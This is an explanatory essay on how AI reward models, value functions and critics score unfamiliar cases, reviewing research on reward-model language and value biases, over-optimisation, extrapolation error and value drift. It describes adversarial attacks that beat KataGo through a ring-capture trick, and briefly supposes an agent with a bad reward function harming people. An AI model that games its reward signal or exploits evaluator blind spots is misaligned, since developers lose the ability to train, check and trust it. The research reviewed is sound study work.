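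Hume's general point of view may work partly by turning a feeling into a rule. After the Kurdi photograph, about ten times as many people signed up for monthly donations to the Swedish fund as in the month before. A standing order continues after the feeling has gone. If the reader decides to give a tenth of her income to people she will never meet, she can check once a year whether she has met that goal, without picturing anyone. Researchers could test whether such a rule makes concern depend less on its cues. They could ask some donors to adopt the rule and give others only stories about victims, then change the photographs and the number of people in need over the following year. Donations from the donors with the rule should depend less on the photographs. They might not depend any more on the numbers, because a tenth of a donor's income is the same sum whether it could save one person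 or fifty.

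## How do AI reward models score cases unlike their training data?

Unlike innate circuits, people who train a chatbot can label abstract cases directly, for example by asking a rater which of two answers about an unjust verdict is better. But raters see only a tiny share of the answers a chatbot could give, so developers train a reward model on the raters' choices and use it to score the rest. Its score for an unfamiliar answer depends partly on those choices and partly on what the network learned before it was trained on them.

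### Learning from comparisons

Most developers connect scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a woman asks how to apologise to a neighbour. Answer A briefly advises her to admit she was wrong, and answer B gives her a long list of excuses. Both scores start at 0, so the formula gives A a 50 percent chance of being picked. When a rater picks A, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Training raises A's score and lowers B's by the error times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the scores become 0.25 and −0.25, and A's predicted chance rises to 62 percent. If a rater picks A again, the error is smaller, 0.38, and the scores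 move to about 0.44 and −0.44. If raters prefer A three times in four, the scores settle about 1.1 apart, because sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75.

The comparisons fix only the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the choices as well as 101.1 and 100. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for one question never changes the fit, and that the constant can differ from question to question. The formula also puts no limit on the score of a third answer that nobody compared with anything.

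### Where the other scores come from

In practice the third answer usually gets a sensible score, because a reward model doesn't store a separate number for each answer. Developers start from a language model that has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text, and add an output that turns its internal representation of an answer into one number. In a simplified version, the score is a weighted sum

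$$r = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is how strongly the answer activates feature $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that training gives to that feature.

Suppose raters prefer answer A, which activates the features "admits fault" and "brief", to answer B, which activates neither. Training raises both weights together until each is about 0.55. The reward model can then use these features to score advice to a court that has convicted the wrong man, even though no rater compared answers about courts. But the raters' labels don't indicate whether they preferred A because it admitted fault or because it was brief, so a long answer urging the court to admit its mistake and a brief one urging it to keep quiet both score about 0.55.

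A reward model gets its inputs from pretraining and its labels from raters, much like the spider predictor in Byrnes's account, which gets its inputs from a learned world model and its labels from an innate alarm. Raters understand abstract things such as courts, so an abstract case is a problem for the reward model only if no rater compared answers about it.

Byrnes thinks a world model has no goals until innate rewards supply them. The features a reward model receives are less neutral, however. They come from a language model trained on text full of people's opinions about what is good and bad, so they may already favour some values over others. Preference training usually adjusts those features as well as the weights on them, which makes it hard to tell where a given score came from.

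### New tasks, languages and styles

Reward models handle some kinds of unfamiliar cases better than others. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a scorer that estimates from the record of an AI agent's work whether the agent succeeded. After training on one model's work, the scorer ranked successes above failures for a model it had never seen, averaging 0.795 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a second model to the training data raised this to 0.835, close to the figure of about 0.86 for familiar models. But on benchmarks missing from the training data, the scorer did no better than a network with no training in scoring, however much other data it had learned from, so it seems to have learned what success looks like on particular kinds of tasks.

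Reward models can also give the same answer different scores in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four evaluators were reward models, and four were general language models asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The evaluators were often right about which of two answers was better more than 90 percent of the time, but the level of their scores shifted from language to language. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions scored higher than the English, French and Italian ones. For the reward models, scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81).

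Differences in scores between languages matter when developers use a single cut-off to decide which answers are acceptable. With the same cut-off for every language, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of the two answers accepted the premise. A reward model gave that answer −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it, although it scored the other answer higher in both languages.

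One possible reason is that raters compare answers to the same question, normally in the same language, so the comparison formula doesn't set the overall score level for each language. That can't be the whole explanation, because the language models that rated answers from 1 to 5 had the same bias. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models score a language more leniently when they are more uncertain about what counts as good writing in it. Scores did rise with the model's uncertainty, but they still differed by language after the researchers controlled for uncertainty.

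A reward model may also learn one idea of a good answer and apply it to people who want something else. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four answers that differed mainly in style. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that only that answer suited. For example, one request was for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another was for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. The best reward model preferred the suitable answer in 70 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. The best score for picking it out of all four was 49 percent, compared with 25 for guessing. Since language models wrote both the requests and the answers, real users might disagree with some of the intended choices. But the result suggests that reward models are much better at judging general quality than how well an answer suits a particular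 person's request.

Reward models also do worse when benchmark questions are new. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* mostly from unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, though the drop exaggerates the effect of novelty because the new benchmark offers four answers instead of two. The best model tested averaged 84 percent overall, but only 66 percent on instructions such as answering without the letter u. The benchmark also tests whether reward models give similar scores to equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow.

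Studies differ on how much wording affects reward models' accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that paraphrasing every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points. But in *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change that should not have affected which answer was better, and found much larger drops. In the original RewardBench, correct solutions to maths problems always put the final answer in a box, and incorrect ones put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent. The model had partly learned to rely on a format that happened to accompany correct answers, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right because its coin was always there. Ordinary paraphrases leave such features in place, which may be why they reduce accuracy less.

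Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On the hardest chat questions, this roughly halved the average drop in accuracy, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, even though most of the changes weren't paraphrases. But accuracy on the unchanged questions fell from 70.6 to 66.4 percent.

### Love or freedom

If pretraining fills in what the comparisons leave open, reward models built on different language models should disagree about values even when they are trained on the same preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. For each question, they recorded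 the score each model gave to every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit.

On questions about the best thing, the reward models based on Llama gave higher ranks than the Gemma-based ones to words about a person's own goals and abilities, such as "success", and lower ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. These differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models also favoured words for fairness and authority, while the Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. A developer who wants a chatbot to care about unjust verdicts might therefore get different results from the same raters, depending on which language model the reward model started from.

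The original Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before anyone had trained them on preferences. They only predicted how text would continue, so "love" was a prediction of the next word. It became a value when developers built a reward model on the same network.

To see whether more labels would close the gap, the researchers trained new reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. About 100,000 comparisons mostly closed it in their experiments, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after the same number. A Llama and Gemma pair that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the original language model, also still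 differed from each other. The experiments tested only two dimensions of value, so it is unclear how much data would correct the rest.

An earlier study by the same group, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), introduced the method. It found that two reward models from one developer gave their highest scores to different words, one to "LOVE" and the other to "freedom". It also compared the ten reward models' rankings with those of 12,515 website visitors, who had voted about 1.8 million times on pairs of things from Wikipedia. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.29 between reward models and people and 0.55 between reward models. A reward model and the public therefore put two things in the same order roughly 65 percent of the time, and two reward models did so roughly 78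 percent of the time.

Some disagreements were harmless, such as the one over "Universe", which people ranked first and reward models ranked around 320th on average. Others were disturbing. The public ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th, and one model gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appeared mostly in hateful answers that raters rejected, so the models learned to penalize the words themselves. If so, the raters' labels were right, but the models learned the wrong concept from them. Many reward models also gave higher scores to more common words, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were.

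The website's visitors weren't a representative sample, and chatbots rarely give one-word answers. But that rarity makes the test useful for this question, because preference data contain few such answers, so the scores must come mostly from generalisation.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that, in longer answers too, every reward model it tested slightly favoured or penalised text typical of certain language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4.

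### When training pushes answers away from the comparisons

Even a reward model that judges ordinary answers well soon has to score strange ones, because developers use its scores to train the chatbot. This training moves the chatbot's answers towards whatever scores highest and away from the answers that raters compared.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. Its choices between pairs of answers served as labels for smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In one method, a chatbot wrote many answers, a small reward model picked its favourite, and the researchers checked how the large one scored that choice. The score from the large model followed

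$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. If, for example, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the true reward rises to 1 when $d$ is 2 and falls back to 0 when $d$ is 4, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. More comparisons and larger reward models reduced it, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than guessing.

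Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that a reward model's accuracy on familiar answers is a poor guide to how it will score new ones. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random starting weights and in which sample of text they saw. They then trained five reward models from each, using the same comparisons but different random seeds. At the largest size, the 25 reward models judged summaries of Reddit posts correctly 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Training a chatbot on one reward model's scores made the reward models disagree more about its answers.

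Over-optimisation has persisted through several changes in method. Many developers stopped using a separate reward model and trained chatbots directly on the comparisons, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern with this approach. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, then asked how much a given number of comparisons can buy. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true quality varies independently, with a standard deviation of $s$. If developers have $M$ comparisons and let the chatbot move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement can't exceed

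$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. With $p$ equal to 1 and no limit from $K$, a thousand comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Letting the chatbot move further than the comparisons justify adds nothing to this limit and risks over-optimisation.

In this model, each comparison gives information only about the answers compared. Real reward models also generalise from one answer to another, but when Aouad and colleagues trained some on up to 300,000 comparisons, the same curve still explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. This suggests that collecting more labels of the same kind is a slow way to make a reward model reliable far from its training data. The fit doesn't prove that generalisation contributes little, because other mechanisms could produce a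 similar curve.

### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

Reward models can disagree about unfamiliar answers, so developers can train several and combine their scores. Suppose raters compared only recipes, emails and computer code, and five reward models trained on those comparisons score an answer that defends secret trials. One common method averages the five scores. A more cautious one subtracts their standard deviation from that average, so disagreement lowers the combined score.

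| | Five scores | Average | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model makes a mistake | 3, −1, −1, 0, −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| All five make the same mistake | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much combining several reward models helps. They used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the winner with an ordinary summary. The larger model rated the winner higher 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3 percent when five models with the same pretraining picked it, and 90 percent when five models with different pretraining picked it. The larger model had learned from the same preference data, so it may have missed errors it shared with the smaller models. Averaging the five models' scores worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

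Those shared errors are the main limit on ensembles. A chatbot trained on an ensemble's scores wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8 percent of answers in the preference data, where raters had not favoured lists. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but the average converges on whatever bias the members share. For the secret trial, an ensemble would help if the five models had picked up different accidental features, but it would not correct an attitude to trials that runs through all the text they learned from. The models' agreement would then make the score look more reliable than it was.

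Another approach trains a single reward model to estimate its own uncertainty. One such model, URM, scored 73.9 on RewardBench 2, while an ordinary reward model built on the same version of Llama scored 73.1. A newer ordinary model, built on that version but trained on newly curated preference data, scored 84.1, so better data seem to have helped far more than estimating uncertainty did. These benchmarks test only the scores a model gives, so they can't show whether its uncertainty estimate rises when it should. The language results also give some reason to doubt simple penalties, because subtracting points for uncertainty would correct only part of that bias. Even with a perfect estimate, developers would learn only that nobody had labelled secret trials, and someone would still have to decide what the label should be.

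### Reasoning and written principles

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. *mR3* (2025) trained models to do this in many languages. Its best model, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 85 percent accuracy across four benchmarks. That was 4.2 points better than an earlier multilingual reward model more than three times its size, and 0.9 points better than its much larger teacher model. But *mR3* attributes the gains to its multilingual training data, so they don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

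Results outside the training subjects are modest. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained specialist evaluators in three subjects and combined them into one that writes out its judgements. The combined evaluator was right 61.0 percent of the time on general chat, which was not one of the three subjects, up from 59.4 percent before training. On one test of creative writing it scored 65.0 percent, compared with 67.7 percent for a model trained on all the subjects together. Reasoning didn't remove the language bias either. Zhou and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that reasons before answering, and the share of safety answers that passed a single cut-off still varied by 33 percentage points between languages. That model is small by late 2026 standards, and a stronger one might do better.

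In an unlabelled case, reasoning can bring out a connection that a single score might not reflect. The model's reasoning could link the fact that nobody can check the evidence in a secret trial to raters' preference for code whose results people could check. It could just as easily include the point that secrecy protects witnesses. The comparisons about code never set the relative weight of these considerations, so preferences from pretraining may determine which one prevails.

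Developers can also write down what they want. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), the reward is a list of written criteria, with positive weights for useful content and negative weights for errors. The researchers developed it for medical questions, such as how to weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding in an 82-year-old who keeps falling. A model trained with this reward also improved on questions from other professions. Its score rose from 0.189 to 0.255 on a test of law and finance, and from 0.345 to 0.425 on one that included chemistry and consulting. With a simpler reward that left out the method's repairs, the gains were only 0.012 and 0.047. These results are encouraging, but the tests measured the trained model's answers, not how well the medical criteria score answers in other fields. The model could have learned careful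 habits from medicine that improved its answers about law, even if the medical criteria would be useless for scoring those answers.

Of these remedies, a written principle comes closest to supplying the missing label. "Nobody should go to prison on evidence they can't challenge" covers secret trials whether or not a rater ever saw one. The evaluator still has to use concepts it learned in pretraining to recognise which cases the principle covers, including a hearing that is public except for the one witness who matters. It may also apply a written standard unevenly. Zhou and colleagues gave the same written scoring instructions to every language model they asked for ratings, but the models still gave the same answer a higher mark in Hindi than in French.

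## How do AI value functions behave in unfamiliar states?

A reward model trained on comparisons scores finished answers, whereas a value function estimates future reward before the outcome is known, as in a half-played game or a half-written proof. People rarely label such situations, so the value function gets its labels from the agent's experience and, in many systems, from its own estimates at later steps.

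### Learning from later estimates

An agent could wait until a game ends and use the result as the label for every position along the way. Many systems instead update after each step. The label for the state the agent has just left is

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma V(\text{next})$$

where $r$ is the reward for that step, $V(\text{next})$ is the value function's own estimate for the following state, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. It resembles the defer-to-predictor mode that Byrnes proposes for the brain.

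Bootstrapping passes value backwards from later states to earlier ones. Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C and always finds a prize worth 10 as it leaves C. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the value of C becomes 10, B becomes 9 and A becomes 8.1.

Errors spread the same way. Suppose there is no prize, but C has a side door that the agent has never opened, and the network wrongly estimates the value of opening it at 10. If the agent values each room by the best action available there, the values again become 10, 9 and 8.1. This one error makes the agent overvalue A and B, even if it has walked through both hundreds of times.

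### Why the best-looking guess is usually too high

A network's guesses about untried actions will be too high for some and too low for others. Averaging the guesses would cancel out much of the error, but many systems take the highest one:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(\text{next}, a)$$

Here $Q(\text{next}, a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in the next state.

Suppose ten unfamiliar actions are all worth 0, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the maximum selects the overestimate, and bootstrapping then spreads the error.

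If every earlier state also offers ten such actions with fresh errors, the overestimate grows at each step back:

| Steps back | Calculation | Average overestimate in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 1.54 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 × (1.39 + 1.54) | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 × (2.63 + 1.54) | 3.8 |
| 10 | the same rule, repeated | 9.0 |
| No limit | 0.9 × 1.54 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 13.9 |

The agent ends up expecting a reward of about 14 in a world with no rewards. In practice, networks tend to make similar errors for similar actions, so taking the maximum inflates the estimate less than it does here.

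### Trying the action

An agent that can act will usually discover this kind of mistake. It takes the action it values at 1.54, gets nothing, lowers its estimate, and then tries whichever action now looks best. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that overestimates help an agent explore, because they lead it to collect the data that corrects them. Underestimates can last longer. If an agent wrongly estimates an action's value at −1 and always prefers another action, it never tries the first one and so never corrects the estimate.

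Some agents have to learn from a fixed dataset. Suppose one learns to prescribe from old hospital records and overestimates the value of a dose that no doctor ever gave. Rereading the records won't correct the mistake, because they contain no results for that dose. When the agent updates the value of an earlier treatment, it may assume that this dose will follow, and so overestimate that treatment too. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) called this problem *extrapolation error*.

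Further training can make the problem worse. Networks give similar values to similar inputs, so an overestimate can raise the values of similar actions, which may then raise the overestimate further. Common remedies keep the agent close to the actions in the data or lower its estimates for other actions. Both make the agent less likely to find a good treatment that nobody tried.

Collecting its own experience doesn't fully protect an agent from extrapolation error. *For SALE* (2023) reports the error in an agent that was still gathering experience. Its method represented actions with many more dimensions, which made untried actions look much more different from familiar ones.

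### The ring of stones

The best-known failure of a value function in an unfamiliar state comes from KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Bootstrapping doesn't explain the failure, because KataGo's value head learns to predict the winner from the results of finished games it played against itself, and those labels are correct.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program only to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. Their first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this strategy with a simple rule, a new adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then captured the ring by filling all the empty points next to it.

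For most of the game, KataGo's value head typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99 percent. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

KataGo searches possible continuations before each move. When it searched 4,096 positions per move, it was already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. More search helps only partly because KataGo uses the same value head to judge the positions the search reaches.

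People could repeat the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Other players used the attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

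### Defences that worked until someone trained a new adversary

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a newer network, even when that network searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

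*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence in later networks and tried two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues and, for December 2023, those in *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI.

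| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
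| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show how the defences rank. None withstood a newly trained adversary, but they did make attacks harder. For example, another adversary won 81 percent of games against the network from the nine-round defence when that network searched 512 positions, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096.

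Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed that two attacks that looked different at first were also variations on it. One exception was a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the failure. A network combining the two designs cut one adversary's success rate from about 70 to 24 percent, but an adversary trained specifically against it might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. They also conclude that these programs don't represent ring shapes as a distinct feature, though amateurs easily learn to recognise them. If so, the failure is partly in the value head's inputs, as it seemed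 to be for the CoinRun agent that didn't represent the coin. These win rates are from 2024 or earlier, and current versions of KataGo may do better.

### Value heads in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus the answer so far, and each new token is an action. The reward often comes only at the end, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A critic estimates the final reward from the answer so far, which helps developers assign credit to different parts of the answer. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a line of algebra, that line gets a credit of about 0.3.

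The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) found that existing methods with critics use them only to reduce noise in the training signal. These methods don't choose tokens by taking the highest value, so they avoid the runaway overestimate in the ten-action example. A bad critic can still give credit to the wrong steps.

Many developers have dropped critics. The most common alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, every token in a correct answer gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.25, even if the token was part of a good step.

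*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives two reasons for choosing GRPO. A critic is usually about as large as the model it helps train, so it adds a lot of computation. It also has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is especially hard when the model may later revise what it wrote. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after that. Critics remain standard in other areas of reinforcement learning.

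### How critics misjudge unfinished answers

Developers often made the value function, or critic, by copying a reward model, since both turn text into a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this could ruin training on long mathematical answers. The reward model had learned to score only complete answers, so it gave low scores to unfinished ones, and the lowest to those that had barely begun. The critic's scores therefore tended to rise as an answer went on, which made early tokens look better than they were. The language model learned to write shorter answers, and its results got worse.

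Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on unfinished answers from a fixed language model. They also used the final reward, instead of the critic's own estimates, as the label for every token. This gives the reward full weight at every token. With the usual settings, its weight shrinks by 5 percent for each token further back, so only about 0.6 percent reaches a token 100 places before the end. Together, the two changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0.

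A critic can also do badly on steps unlike those it has seen. *VinePPO* (2024) estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the language model finish it many times and counting the successes. When the critic had to pick the best of five next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors were larger at later steps. The researchers suspect that it had memorised typical openings and couldn't generalise to later steps, which vary more.

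Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics' estimates often stayed nearly flat while the true chance of success changed sharply. They call this *value flattening*. Part of the cause is that every token in an answer gets the same label, $R$. If $v_t$ is the estimate after token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average estimate over the $T$ tokens, the error for one answer is

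$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. Suppose a correct answer has two steps whose true chances of success are 0.2 and 0.8. Accurate estimates have an error of 0.34, while estimates of 0.5 for both have an error of 0.25. Training on many answers that pass through the same two states would correct this, but long answers rarely repeat each other exactly. In simple mazes, where Li and colleagues could calculate the true values, the flattening got worse as the maze grew. Training the critic on three widely spaced points per answer reduced the flattening.

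A critic can closely match its training labels and still be inaccurate. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that a critic trained partly on its own estimates soon matched its labels almost perfectly, while training remained unstable. The labels already contained the critic's errors, so the match was weak evidence of accuracy. Some critics also predicted rewards below 0 or above 1, which were impossible in the task. Limiting the predictions to the possible range and using the final reward as the label made training more stable.

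Missing labels can also distort training. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers sometimes discard answers that reach the length limit before they finish. If neither the language model nor the critic learns from these answers, training rewards success only among finished answers, and more answers can go unfinished. To prevent this, Zhou, Mang and colleagues let the critic learn from the unfinished answers too.

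### Critics return for long tasks

Critics are more attractive when each attempt takes a lot of time and computing power. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to fix a bug, so running it 16 times to get a group average is wasteful. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a critic on one attempt per task, and used the method for GLM-5.2, a large open model. To keep the critic stable, they trained it extensively beforehand, updated it twice for each update of the agent, and froze part of its network. On a test of real software problems, the smaller model in their experiments solved 29.8 percent when trained this way, compared with 27.0 percent when trained with an improved version of GRPO.

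Training on a single attempt per task doesn't always require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compared each attempt's reward with the average for a batch of different tasks, and training stayed stable for 6,000 updates. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) keeps the critic but has it reason in words before giving an estimate.

A November 2026 study by Wei and colleagues helps to explain the mixed results. In more than 1,200 training runs, critics generally helped when each update used few attempts, and their advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. For agents working in a computer terminal, methods with a critic beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, but roughly tied with it at 2,048. GRPO tended to need more attempts to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. Critics therefore seem most useful when experience is scarce, which is also when they have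 seen the fewest states.

### Where the comparison with the brain breaks down

The table compares the three kinds of learned evaluator. The entries for visceral predictors follow Byrnes's hypothesis, which nobody has confirmed in detail.

| | Visceral predictor | Reward model | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | An innate reaction, or the predictor's own later output | People's or AIs' judgements of answers | Rewards, often combined with its own later estimates |
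| Inputs | Whatever is active in the world model, including imagined things | Usually a question and a finished answer | The current state, such as a board position or unfinished answer |
| Do labels keep coming? | Yes, throughout life, but some predictors may pause learning | Usually not after developers finish training it | Yes while the agent trains on new experience; a fixed dataset adds none |
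| Can its output trigger reward? | Yes, through innate circuits | Yes, its score is the reward | Normally no, but it affects which actions the agent learns |
| Typical failure in new cases | A false alarm that confirms itself, as in a phobia | A high score for an answer unlike any that raters compared | Overvaluing untried actions, or confidently misjudging a rare position |

In most AI systems, the reward doesn't depend on the value function. An agent that overvalues opening a door can open it, get no reward and learn from that. In the brain, a visceral predictor may influence the reward itself, so acting on a mistaken prediction doesn't always expose the mistake, as phobias show.

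Go also provides a test for mistakes, because KataGo either keeps the ring or loses it. There is no comparable test for whether the reader cares too much or too little about the verdict. Her predictors can be wrong about how her body will react, but that is different from being wrong about injustice.

The success of GRPO doesn't suggest that brains could do without learned evaluators either. GRPO needs many attempts from the same starting point, and a person can't repeat a situation exactly. Developers can also discard the critic after training because the finished language model doesn't need it to write an answer, whereas on Byrnes's account a person's evaluators guide her choices for life.

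Learning from a fixed dataset is closer to the reader's position, but she can still find out that the defendant was guilty or hear an argument that changes how she sees the case. KataGo's network stays fixed during a game, so the same trick can work again in the next one. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, so a human player can correct this blind spot before losing a game to it.

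## Would a brain-like agent extend its values predictably or drift?

A *brain-like agent* is a hypothetical AI with a fixed reward function, a world model that keeps growing, and learned evaluators, arranged the way Byrnes and some other researchers think the brain is arranged. Unlike KataGo during a game, it would never stop learning. If developers gave it something like the reader's innate reactions and let it grow up among people, unjust verdicts might come to bother it as they bother her. But it might then learn far more than she will, and its values would have to cover cases nobody had imagined. *Value drift* is a change in an agent's values that could not be predicted from its earlier values and that the agent would not have endorsed beforehand.

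### What a forecaster would need to know

An agent that keeps learning from its innate signals without limit should come to want whatever its reward function scores highest, so someone who knows only those signals can still forecast its values. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers an agent whose only social reward comes from believing that people feel pleasure. He thinks it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with something that feels more bliss. People's values are much harder to predict from innate signals alone, since much the same human instincts have accompanied both slavery and its abolition.

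Knowing the agent's upbringing as well should help predict its values. Brown and Young, for instance, predicted which coloured shapes their agents would prefer from the agents' training history. Byrnes agrees that upbringing matters, but he thinks that no upbringing can make up for a bad enough reward function. An agent that keeps learning also eventually learns from the real world, which its programmers can't design.

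A third forecaster might look only at what the agent values now. Byrnes describes a man leading a long and successful disarmament project because he desperately wants to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he can see that the project would suffer. His present values predict his future ones, but only because he can foresee the change and refuse it.

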